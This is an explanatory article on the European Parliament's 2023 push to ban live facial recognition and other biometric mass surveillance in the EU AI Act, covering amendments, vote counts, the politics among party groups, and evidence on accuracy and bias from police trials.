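# The European Parliament's Push to Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU AI Act

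## What did the Parliament vote to ban in June 2023?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few and sets requirements for others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to rewrite large parts of the proposal, including its rules on facial recognition. Members wanted to ban all live facial recognition in public places, to allow searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval, and to ban face databases built by collecting images in bulk. Campaigners called their target "biometric mass surveillance", which is not a legal term in the Act. They meant biometric monitoring of people in public who are not individually suspected of anything.

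An EU law of this kind begins with a Commission proposal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, explains that the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then decide on an equal footing. Inside the Parliament, committees work on the text first. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) shared the AI Act. All members then vote in plenary to set the Parliament's position for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final wording. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, just before the trilogue. That position had no legal force, whereas a finished regulation applies directly in every member state.

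The proposal had several tiers of risk. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to national governments, placed live identification by police in the top tier, "unacceptable risk", which was banned with limited exceptions. Other remote identification was "high-risk", which meant it was lawful but subject to duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Systems that guess emotions or sort people into categories came with a duty to inform the people affected. There were no restrictions on confirming a person's identity, as a phone does.

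Verification compares one face with one stored record to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, while identification compares a face with many records to find out who the person is. Remote biometric identification (RBI), a narrower category, means identifying people at a distance by comparing their face, gait or other bodily features with a database, without knowing beforehand whether they will be present.

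Real-time RBI does all of this without significant delay, while post RBI runs later on recorded material such as CCTV footage. The Commission's definitions, which the AI-Regulation chair in Grenoble compiled in *Facial Recognition* (2021), counted "limited short delays" as real-time so that police could not avoid the rule by briefly delaying the video. The Parliament deleted the word "short" from this definition.

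A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to the public, whoever owns it. Streets, stations and shops count, even if entry requires a ticket or has an age limit. Homes, offices and factories normally don't count, and neither does anything online. The Parliament added schools, sports grounds and festivals to the examples. It also specified that a system still counts as RBI when a sign warns visitors about it or when they have consented.

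### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed to ban real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces only when it was used for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children, or to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. The third exception was by far the widest. It let police look for suspects in any of 32 offences taken from the European Arrest Warrant, provided that national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years. These offences include terrorism, murder and rape, but also swindling, forgery and trafficking in endangered plants.

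Each exception would have applied only in member states that passed detailed rules allowing it, and a state could choose to allow none. Police would then have needed approval for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In urgent cases, they could have started using the system and requested approval during or after the use. European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021) interpreted the arrangement as an attempt to "nationalise" the dispute over a ban, since policing remains largely a national power.

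The ban did not cover many uses of remote biometric identification (RBI). According to European Law Blog, participants at a workshop that included officials from three Commission departments agreed that shops, transport companies and stadiums could keep using live RBI, as could public authorities for purposes other than law enforcement. Anyone, including the police, could use post RBI.

The Commission's text was more permissive than the word "ban" suggests, but these users, including private companies, still had rules to follow. Developers of any RBI system, live or post, had to submit it to an outside assessor unless they fully applied official EU standards. No user could act on a match until at least two people had confirmed it. Existing data protection law, which already prohibits most biometric identification in principle, continued to apply. In February 2020 a French court had relied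 on it to reject facial recognition at the gates of two high schools. For police, the equivalent law permits biometric processing only where "strictly necessary".

### What the amendments changed

The European Parliament (2023) voted to ban live RBI mostly by deleting text. Amendments 220 to 223 removed all three exceptions and the words "for the purpose of law enforcement". This left a flat prohibition on "the use of 'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces". Because there were no exceptions left to authorise, amendments 229 to 231 removed the authorisation procedure and each country's option to allow exceptions.

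Parliament removed the exceptions for police. It also deleted the six words that limited the clause to law enforcement, which extended the ban to everyone else, including supermarkets, football clubs and railway companies. Denmark's police, and in some circumstances Ireland's, would still have been outside the live ban, because both countries have treaty opt-outs from EU rules on policing.

Under the Parliament's amendment 227, nobody, including private companies, could use post RBI to analyse recorded footage of publicly accessible spaces, except law enforcement in a targeted search connected to a specific serious crime that had already taken place. The search had to be strictly necessary and have "pre-judicial authorisation". Members almost certainly meant a judge's approval in advance, and the European Parliament's summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, uses the term "judicial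 authorisation". Unlike the Commission's procedure for live searches, this one had no provision for urgent cases.

Amendment 227 ties the exception for serious crimes to Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists the areas of cross-border crime where the EU may set minimum criminal rules. eucrim's *10 Years after Lisbon* gives the original ten: terrorism, organised crime, human trafficking, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, the sexual exploitation of women and children, corruption, computer crime, money laundering, and the forging of bank cards or other means of payment.

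The list is exhaustive unless governments add to it. They did so once before the vote, when *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2332 on identifying the violation of Union restrictive measures* (2022) added breaches of EU sanctions.

Article 83(1) does not list ordinary murder, kidnapping or armed robbery, all of which are among the Commission's 32 offences. A killing by terrorists or a criminal organisation could qualify as terrorism or organised crime, but a man murdering his neighbour would not. On the plain wording, police could have asked a judge for permission to run facial recognition on CCTV to investigate card counterfeiting, but not to investigate that murder. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) and the Parliament's own summary both describe the exception as covering "serious crimes", which makes it sound much broader than it was. Perhaps the drafters wanted a ready-made list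 of grave offences and did not check it for gaps. Article 83(1) describes areas of crime rather than defining offences, so "as defined in" arguably leaves a court some room for interpretation, but it is hard to see a court including a crime the treaty does not mention.

Amendment 225 had no counterpart in the Commission's proposal. It would ban AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which is the bulk collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV. Clearview AI is the company best known for this practice. The ban has no exception for police, but it covers only "untargeted" scraping, so it would seem not to apply to an investigator who gathers pictures of one named suspect. The clause is also aimed at systems that build databases. It is less clear from the wording whether it would stop someone from searching a database that another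 company had already built by scraping.

The three bans also attach to different acts:

| Measure | Acts banned | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI (amendment 220) | Use | None |
| Post RBI (amendment 227) | Putting into service, use | Police search for a listed crime, with a judge's approval |
| Untargeted scraping (amendment 225) | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | None |

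"Placing on the market" means making a product available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use or starting to use it oneself. A company could therefore not lawfully sell a scraping tool in the EU. It could still sell a live RBI system, and the offence would begin only when the buyer ran it in a public place. The Commission had already limited the clause on live systems to "use", and the Parliament kept that limit. This makes some sense, because the same software could run lawfully inside a private factory, but it means that enforcement depends entirely on catching the user.

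Members also wanted to stop EU companies from exporting systems meant for banned practices. Amendment 147 therefore extends the Act to providers who sell "AI systems referred to in Article 5", the article containing the bans, outside the Union. This clearly covers scraping tools, but it is doubtful that it covers live RBI, since Article 5 would not forbid the sale of such a system even within the EU.

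The Parliament also voted to ban biometric systems that categorise people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, except for approved therapeutic uses. It voted to ban emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education as well.

### Four cases under both texts

If a child went missing at a railway station, police might want to check the live cameras against her photograph. The Commission's text would allow this if their country had adopted the exception for victims and missing children and a judge or independent authority approved. If the child might already be on a train, they could start at once and seek approval later. Gross gave the search for a kidnapped child as an example of the exception's purpose. The Parliament's text would forbid the live search however urgent it was, although officers could still watch the screens themselves.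 They could search recorded footage only if a listed crime had already taken place. Evidence that traffickers had taken the girl would meet that condition, but her wandering off would not, nor, as the text is worded, would abduction by a parent.

The Commission's ban would not cover a shop that scans customers' faces at the door for known shoplifters, because a shop is not a law enforcement authority. The shop would still need a system that met the high-risk requirements and a valid ground under data protection law, which might be hard but not impossible to find. Gross cited the Danish football club Brøndby IF, which has used live facial recognition since July 2019 to spot banned fans outside its stadium and accepted a set of safeguards to get the data protection authority's approval. Under the Parliament's text, both the shop and the club would have to stop, even if they posted a notice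 at the entrance. The shop also could not scan the day's recordings after closing, because the exception for recorded footage is only for law enforcement.

The Commission's proposal would not have banned police from searching CCTV footage after an attack, and the Act itself would not have required a judge's approval. Gross named the analysis of footage after the G20 summit in Hamburg as a permitted use, with the high-risk duties and existing data protection law as the safeguards. The Parliament's text would let police run a targeted search for the attacker after a terrorist bombing, once a judge had approved it, but not after a fatal stabbing with no link to terrorism or organised crime. Investigators may not know in the first hours which kind of attack it was, and the amendment does not specify what a judge should do then. Tracking an attacker still at large through live cameras would be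 illegal in either case.

Both the Commission's and the Parliament's texts allow people to unlock a phone by face, because the phone verifies its owner against a record the owner supplied. In the Commission's text, this followed from the definition of remote biometric identification (RBI). The Parliament explicitly excluded verification from both that definition and the high-risk list. But it also broadened the list by dropping the word "remote", so one-to-many identification at close range could count as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of harm. A gym gate that identifies each arriving member from a stored list of faces might therefore have been subject to requirements that did not apply to unlocking a phone.

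## Who built the majority for the ban?

The Parliament first called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in October 2021, twenty months before it voted on the AI Act, in a resolution on how police and courts use AI. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), drafted the resolution for LIBE, and the plenary adopted it by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution was not binding, but the members who would negotiate the AI Act now knew what most of their colleagues wanted.

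*Our voices have been heard*, published by Reclaim Your Face, the civil society coalition campaigning for a ban, describes what MEPs demanded. They asked the Commission to end any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces, if necessary by taking governments to court. They also wanted police to stop using private face databases such as Clearview AI's. They called for a permanent ban on automated recognition of gait and voice in public, but only a moratorium on facial identification by police, until it could be shown to comply with fundamental rights. These demands covered only law enforcement, and the extension to shops and stadiums came later.

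The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the Parliament, tried to weaken the text. According to Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*, the plenary refused to remove the call for a ban from the report by the civil liberties committee (LIBE). The EPP had therefore lost this argument before anyone tabled an amendment to the AI Act.

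Support had looked weaker in April 2021. Days before the Commission published its proposal, 40 of the 705 members, fewer than 6%, wrote to ask it for an outright ban on biometric surveillance in public places. The signatories came from several groups. Signing a letter takes more initiative than voting for a resolution, so the number of signatures is not really comparable to the number of votes.

### Reclaim Your Face and the open letter

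European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, coordinates the Reclaim Your Face campaign, which began in November 2020. The campaign's core members included Access Now, La Quadrature du Net in France and Homo Digitalis in Greece. It also recruited partners from outside digital rights, including Football Supporters Europe, a Spanish Roma foundation and the trade union federation UNI-Europa.

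The coalition listed only four members of the Parliament as supporters. Patrick Breyer and Marcel Kolaja were Pirates who sat with the Greens/EFA group, while Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Kateřina Konečná belonged to The Left. Both groups were among the smaller ones, so the campaign also needed S&D and the liberals of Renew Europe to win a vote.

The coalition's main public tool was a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that the Commission must respond to if it collects a million signatures. It had just over 61,000 in October 2021 and 71,000, about 7% of what it needed, by the time of an open letter in 2022. EDRi's *EU Parliament sends a global message to protect human rights from AI* (2023), published on 11 May, mentioned "tens of thousands" of supporters. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), published on 27 June, put the number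 at a quarter of a million people. The initiative's support is unlikely to have tripled in six weeks, so the larger number presumably includes other petitions.

Fifty-three organisations signed the open letter to members. AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance* lists its five demands. The signatories wanted the ban to cover private as well as public users, to include retrospective as well as real-time remote biometric identification, and to have no exceptions. They also wanted members to end discriminatory or manipulative biometric categorisation and to properly address the risks of emotion recognition. The Parliament's eventual position met the first demand in full and went a long way towards meeting the others.

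In the same month as the letter, organisations from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium met the two co-rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache of Renew and Brando Benifei of S&D, as well as Birgit Sippel, a German S&D member. Reclaim Your Face reported that, after the meeting, Tudorache announced he would personally table amendments for a more comprehensive ban.

The meeting, the promise and the later text are documented, but they do not prove that campaigners changed Tudorache's mind. By the coalition's own account, he made his announcement because he had listened to colleagues in most of the political groups, several of whom had publicly committed to a full ban. A co-rapporteur needs a majority, and the vote on the 2021 resolution had shown which members might provide one. The coalition took those colleagues' commitments as a sign of its influence. That is plausible, but some of them had wanted a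 ban before the letter, and Vitanov had drafted a resolution calling for one. Campaigners probably influenced Tudorache mostly through the members whose votes he needed.

### Was LIBE in charge?

LIBE's chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, also claimed some credit for the bans in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, presenting them as the result of the committee's effort to make AI compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023).

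This is accurate for the 2021 resolution, which LIBE prepared alone, but only partly accurate for the AI Act. LIBE shared that file with IMCO under Rule 58, the joint committee procedure, which the Parliament reserves for important matters that cannot be divided between committees. The rapporteurs write a single draft, and members of both committees debate and vote on it together, so neither committee could have adopted the ban on its own.

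IMCO and LIBE divided the work along the law's two legal bases. The committees' report, European Parliament (2023), cites Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market (IMCO's area), and Article 16, which covers data protection (LIBE's). Benifei came from IMCO and Tudorache from LIBE. Some groups had separate negotiators, known as shadow rapporteurs, for each committee. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) notes, for example, that Kim van Sparrentak negotiated for the Greens in IMCO. The European Parliament's plenary minutes name both committees, with IMCO first.

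"LIBE-led" therefore fairly describes where the idea came from, but not who decided. The published roll call lists voters by political group, not by committee, so we can't tell from it whether IMCO's members would have backed the ban by themselves.

### The committee votes of 11 May 2023

After about a year and a half of negotiations, the two committees voted on the whole text on 11 May 2023. The official list of names, the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), records 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining. The Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, gave 84 in favour, and many news reports repeated that figure, but a count of the names in favour gives 83.

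Of the 29 EPP members who voted, 26 supported the text, which included the live ban. No member of The Left voted for it. Konečná and Pelletier, half of the campaign's listed supporters in the Parliament, voted against. Konečná later told the plenary that the rules on AI in education, hiring and dismissals were too weak. EDRi has written that members from all seven political groups agreed to the deal, which may be true of the negotiators but not of the members who voted.

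The committees also voted separately on the biometric ban, but the published counts conflict. *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*, from the Brussels news service Agence Europe, gives 58 in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions. European Pirates' *AI Act* (2023) gives 57:36:10, which in the usual order means 36 against and 10 abstentions. The official roll call covers only the final vote, so it cannot resolve the discrepancy.

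The Pirates' order is more believable. Agence Europe itself reported that the EPP opposed the ban, and a group that opposes a measure and requests a separate vote on it does not normally abstain. The Pirates' figure of 57 is also plausible, because S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left had exactly 57 members voting on the final text that day. The ban would have received 57 votes if all of them and nobody else had backed it. The match may be a coincidence, since Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, opposed public biometric identification outright, and some Renew members had doubts about the ban.

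### Did the EPP break a deal?

By the 7 June deadline for plenary amendments, the EPP had again tabled the Commission's three exceptions for police: missing people, terrorist attacks and suspects in serious crimes. Its proposal would have kept the ban for private users, as Miapetra Kumpula-Natri of S&D acknowledged in the debate.

Members of other groups reacted angrily. Vitanov told the plenary that the EPP's amendments would make the agreed bans meaningless. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens asked Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, whether he thought it acceptable to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. Clare Daly of The Left accused the EPP of going back on the committee negotiations. After the vote, Benifei said that groups which break pacts lose face.

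Schwab denied that the EPP had betrayed anyone. He said it had also asked for separate votes in committee, and that everyone had known from the start that many members wanted faster police action in cases of missing children and terrorism. The record supports his claim about the separate votes, and Agence Europe's *Political groups divided on remote biometric identification ahead of European Parliament vote* describes the group as having "long opposed" the real-time ban. Schwab himself had abstained in May, so his position was consistent. But he mentioned only two of the three exceptions. In the same debate, his colleague Geoffroy Didier also listed the third and widest, for offences punishable by at least three years in prison.

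Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that the EPP's amendments came as a surprise because the group had already obtained a concession allowing police to use post RBI with a court's authorisation. The article dated this compromise to after the committee vote, but the text the committees adopted on 11 May already contained it, so it must have been agreed earlier. The earlier date strengthens the case against the EPP, because it means 26 of its members voted for a package that included a concession their group had won, and a month later the group tried to reopen the other half of that package.

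The technology site Rocking Robots described a narrower promise, that the EPP would not table "key" votes that might threaten its support for the entire file. In parliamentary jargon, a key vote is one that decides whether a group will back the final text. If that was the whole promise, the EPP arguably kept it. It lost its amendments, but a very large majority of the group still voted for the report, as Benifei himself said in Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*.

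The EPP had openly said that it disliked the ban on live facial recognition before it accepted a compromise containing the ban and then tried to overturn that part on the floor. The two sides describe the terms of the deal differently, so it is unclear whether the EPP broke it. EDRi, citing press reports, attributed the move to the 2024 European elections and the EPP's wish to appeal to conservative voters. It may also matter that the group's chief negotiator, Deirdre Clune, did not mention the exceptions in her speech, whereas Didier, Jeroen Lenaers and several others who had voted for the committee text argued for them.

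### The plenary votes of 14 June 2023

Press reports of the plenary gave different vote totals because members voted on several questions. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023) reported 335 votes to 235 for the ban and 233 to 327 on a new recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law's reasons. The Irish Times reported 268 to 300 on searches for missing people. The amendment numbers below come from the roll-call list in HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023). The list has no totals, so the first three matches between totals and amendments are inferences from what each amendment covered and where it would have gone in the text.

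| Question | Amendment | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live RBI without exceptions | 220–223 | 335 | 235 | Adopted |
| Allow live searches for missing people | 801, first part | 268 | 300 | Rejected |
| Add the EPP's recital on the benefits of live RBI | 800 | 233 | 327 | Rejected |
| Ban automated behavioural surveillance | 776 and 790 (identical) | 277 | 306 | Rejected |
| Adopt the Parliament's whole position | All adopted amendments | 499 | 28 | Adopted |

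Another 38 members abstained on behavioural surveillance and 93 on the whole position.

The majority against an exception for missing children was much smaller than the majority for the ban in general. If 17 members had switched sides, the exception would have passed. Schwab was right that support for it extended beyond his group, the EPP. The group had about 177 members, so at least 90 of the 268 votes for the exception came from outside it. In the debate, Dita Charanzová of Renew had argued that AI could help fight terrorism and that "banning innovation goes far too far".

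EDRi said the margins on the biometric votes ranged from 38 to 94, and described the outcome as neither very close nor a landslide. The upper figure matches the margin on the recital, but the lower one is six votes more than The Irish Times's numbers imply, and the 100-vote margin for the ban itself lies outside the range. Neither discrepancy changes the result, and members can correct their recorded votes afterwards, which may explain the smaller discrepancy but probably not the larger one.

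The 499 votes for the whole position are weak evidence of support for the ban. Members who had just lost on the exceptions could still want the rest of the AI Act, including its rules on ChatGPT and other generative systems, and could hope that national governments would restore the exceptions in trilogue.

The ban's supporters lost on automated behavioural surveillance, software that monitors people in public and flags conduct it classifies as abnormal. In March 2023 the French parliament had backed such a system for the 2024 Paris Olympics. Supporters of the French law said the system would detect abandoned packages and dangerous crowding without scanning faces, although it would analyse gait and gestures. Such software need not identify anyone, so a ban on remote biometric identification (RBI) does not stop it. Breyer (2023) explained in *AI Act*, a week before the vote, that members of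 Renew, S&D, the Greens and The Left had proposed a separate ban on behavioural surveillance.

*Historic vote* (Breyer, 2023) gives the count as 277 to 306, a gap of 29, while EDRi gave 27. The four groups behind the amendment had roughly 350 members, more than enough to pass it, so some must have stayed away, abstained or voted against. The totals alone don't prove that French liberals were among them, but there is some reason to suspect it because their government had sponsored the Olympic law.

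### What campaigners asked for and did not get

The largest gap in the biometric rules was post RBI, the identification of people from recordings. EDRi argued that it can be just as harmful as live identification and wanted a full ban. Cornelia Ernst of The Left asked for one in the plenary debate, and Rooken, on the right, opposed both live and post RBI. A majority for a full ban was always unlikely because the EPP had obtained police access to recordings in the negotiations. Even the restricted version in amendment 227 was put to a separate roll-call vote, which it passed.

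EDRi was also unhappy that the ban on emotion recognition covered only some settings. It considered the science behind these systems flimsy, which would make them as unreliable in a shop as in a classroom.

The Parliament did less to protect migrants. EDRi and its partners wanted to ban AI that helps border forces push people back illegally, as well as discriminatory profiling of people on the move. The committees left both off the list of prohibited practices, and the plenary rejected an attempt to prevent what campaigners call digital pushbacks. Tudorache said the existing bans did protect people on the move. EDRi replied that most harmful uses of AI at the EU's borders would remain legal, and Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) made the same complaint in its headline. In the debate, Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish EPP member, had urged colleagues to reject the migration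 proposals, arguing that they would hinder border control. Ernst had said that The Left would not support any law that helped to perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders.

The plenary also rejected stronger fundamental rights impact assessments and mandatory accessibility requirements for people with disabilities. Other demands fell outside the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and so mostly could not cover the police and asylum databases that hold fingerprints and facial images. EDRi continued to fight over those databases in separate legislation, including the rules on the Eurodac asylum database and on police data exchange (Prüm II).

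## How strong were the arguments for and against the ban?

Supporters of the ban objected that live facial recognition makes mistakes and gives too much power to whoever runs the cameras. The objection about mistakes has weakened since 2023, because the systems British police now use raise very few false alarms. The objection about power gets stronger as accuracy improves, because a camera network that rarely fails to recognise people is a much better tool for following them.

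### The case for a ban

The main institutional statement for a ban came in June 2021 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a ban on AI that recognises faces, gait, voices or other human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". Computer Weekly quoted the heads of both bodies as saying that remote biometric identification (RBI) means "the end of anonymity in those places". The Parliament's ban was narrower because it let police search recordings.

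Police looking for a few people at a railway station have to process the faces of everyone who walks through it, nearly all of whom have given police no reason to look. The regulators wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to inform all these people properly. They expected the loss of anonymity to make people less free to speak, assemble and travel. The Commission conceded in its own recital that live RBI by police could create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from assembling, but it considered some searches important enough to justify these effects.

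In amendment 41, the European Parliament rewrote the recital to add that remote biometric identification (RBI) gives whoever deploys it "a position of uncontrollable power". A shop that scans faces for known shoplifters could look for journalists or union organisers by changing its watchlist, and its customers could not tell the difference. Some operators limit themselves. Essex Police, in south-east England, deletes the face of anyone not on its watchlist in under a second. But passers-by cannot verify this, and the force keeps ordinary CCTV footage of the area for up to 31 days, which someone could in principle search later.

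Writing for EDRi, Jakubowska (2023) argued against exceptions in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, saying that no country can allow a little biometric mass surveillance "without opening the floodgates". A live search can find a child within minutes only if the cameras, the software and the link to a police database are already in place, and searching for somebody else then takes almost no extra work. Her example was Serbia, whose government had twice tried to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras using the exceptions in the Commission's draft. This shows that a government can use the EU's wording to justify a large network, but not that judges would fail to control one.

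London is a better test of whether use spreads. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) first ran live facial recognition (LFR) from vans, then fixed cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London. The Met's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (June 2026) set out an expansion into the West End and listed "prolific shoplifters" beside rapists among the people the cameras had helped to catch. But British police use LFR without dedicated legislation, and in Essex a senior officer approves each deployment. The Commission's exceptions required a national law and approval from outside the police, so London is mostly evidence of what happens without those safeguards, when police authorise themselves.

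### The case for exceptions

In the recitals that the Parliament deleted, the Commission argued that some live searches served a public interest substantial enough to outweigh the risks, as long as a judge or independent authority controlled them. The EPP defended the same exceptions in June 2023, and according to Jakubowska, national governments pressed for them that autumn.

Parliament had accepted that a judge's approval could make searches of recordings lawful, so judicial control was a good argument against its position on live searches. A judge who can assess a request to search recorded footage for a trafficker can presumably also assess a request to search live cameras for the child he abducted.

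Live RBI could help stop only some imminent attacks, because it can find only people whose pictures police already have, and only where police have cameras. It might help a great deal after a bombing, when police know who the bomber is and fear a second attack. Such events are rare, so field trials can't measure the benefit well, but even a low probability of preventing many deaths is worth something.

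The exception for wanted suspects is the hardest to defend. The EDPB and EDPS warned that the number of potential suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify continuous use. They seem to have been right, since Essex Police's watchlists typically hold about 2,200 people for a single day's deployment. A judge reviewing one request at a time might find each reasonable, and the cameras could still end up running every day. A cap on total hours of use would address this more directly than case-by-case approval, but the Commission did not propose one.

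### How many alerts are false?

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, five of which belong to wanted people, and the software detects 90% of wanted people. It will find four or five of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, there will be about 100 false alerts, and only about one alert in 23 will be correct. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, there will be about 10 false alerts, and nearly a third of all alerts will be correct.

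Both rates look tiny because they are shares of all faces scanned, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of alerts are correct. That depends heavily on how many people in the crowd are wanted. The 0.1% rate is a realistic upper limit because British forces must keep false alerts below one per 1,000 faces, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

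Longer watchlists cause more false alerts, because each scanned face has more chances to resemble someone on the list. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that Essex Police uses. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives NPL's results as one false alert per 5,700 faces with 18,000 people on the list, and one per 57,000 with 1,800. If false alerts keep falling in proportion to the length of the list, a search for a single missing child would produce about one per 100 million faces. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the objection about mistakes hardly applies to the most sympathetic exception. The objection about power still applies, because the cameras would have to scan everyone else to find the child.

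### What did field trials find?

Members voting in 2023 could look at ten facial recognition trials that London's Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019, using real watchlists. Researchers watched the last six from police control rooms for Fussey and Murray's *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report* (2019). Across all ten trials, officers stopped people after an alert 27 times and confirmed a correct match only ten times. They made nine arrests. The trials could not measure how many wanted people walked past without triggering an alert.

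Evidence from inside the EU was more limited. In 2017 and 2018, German federal police and the national railway tested facial recognition software from three manufacturers at Berlin's Südkreuz station, with 312 volunteers in the first phase. In January 2020, the interior ministry decided not to install it at stations and airports for the time being. Nice held a three-day trial at its 2019 carnival and declared it a success. Eight volunteers supplied photographs for one part of that trial.

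In the newest independent trial, held in Chelmsford, Essex, in 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past cameras that police were actively using (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The researchers knew who was on the watchlist, so they could count the people the system missed. It identified 50.7% of the people it should have, and false identifications were extremely rare.

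The NPL tested the same technology on footage the Met collected in 2022 and got a detection rate of 89%. Both studies found that conditions such as surroundings affect performance, which may explain part of the gap. The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide to performance on an ordinary street. It weakens the case for exceptions, because a system that misses half the people on its list could easily miss a child on that list.

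The Met's own figures cover far more people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force scanned more than three million faces in a year and had ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. The table shows the results of applying each rate to the imaginary crowd of 100,000, with detection kept at 90%.

| False alarm rate | Origin of the rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
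|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Limit for British police | 100 | 4% |
| 0.01% | Illustration | 10 | 31% |
| 0.002% | NPL test, 1,800 people on the list | 2 | About 70% |
| 0.0003% | Met operations, 2024–25 | 0.3 | 94% |

The argument that live facial recognition mostly picks out the wrong people no longer holds for the best-run police systems. It was reasonable in 2023, and it may still hold for a shop with cheap software and poor photographs.

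### Do the errors fall unevenly?

Amendment 41 warned of errors that depend on age, ethnicity, sex or disability. Researchers writing in Policing Insight say that systems now used in Britain and the United States are no longer less accurate on non-white faces. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, however, argues that test results are only as good as the match between the test faces and the population police will scan.

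The recent trials are inconclusive. Essex Police wrote that neither of its studies found disproportionate false identification. But the Cambridge report, as Wilding and Booth quote it, found that four of the six people misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were, and called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If errors were random, there would be about a 4% chance of at least four of the six people being Black. That justifies a larger test, but six errors are too few to settle much.

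In London, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, and the Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant. That depends on the share of passers-by who were Black. If a quarter were, chance alone would produce at least eight out of ten less than once in a thousand times, compared with about once in 18 if half were. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because false alerts involve passers-by who resemble someone on it.

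The Cambridge researchers also found that the system recognised Black people on the watchlist significantly more often than others. The NPL measured detection rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but did not find the difference statistically significant. Although these identifications are correct, the disparity means that a wanted Black man is more likely to be caught than a wanted white man. Essex Police paused its deployments over the Cambridge results, then scheduled new ones for June 2026 at the same sensitivity setting.

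Better software could close these gaps, but it could not correct a watchlist that already contains too many people from one group. Essex Police does not normally record the demographics of its watchlists. The force's tests looked mainly at race, age and sex, so they offer little evidence on disability.

### Arrests, crime and protest

There is good evidence that live RBI finds wanted people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, over a quarter of them connected with violence against women and girls. That is roughly one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned.

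There is much less evidence on missing people. London Assembly member Garbett (2026) argues in a critical report, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, that police use the cameras mainly to make arrests for theft and not to find missing people. Essex Police says it has safeguarded several people who were missing or at risk, but does not say how many were children.

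In February 2026, British Transport Police began a facial recognition pilot on London's railways that suggests what happens when police look only for serious offenders. According to TfL, the city's transport authority, the watchlist covers people linked to offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, citing the newspaper Metro in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), reported that the police had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. Essex Police used broader watchlists in sixteen deployments it reports online, which scanned about 281,000 faces and led to 44 arrests. The London pilot may have been unlucky, but the contrast fits the regulators' warning that police who want regular results have a reason to widen the list.

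Arrests are also a poor measure of crimes solved or prevented, because police might have found the same people another way. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the Metropolitan Police reported over 170 arrests in Croydon and a 10.5% fall in crime from the year before. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. According to Big Brother Watch, the Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime levels during or after deployments.

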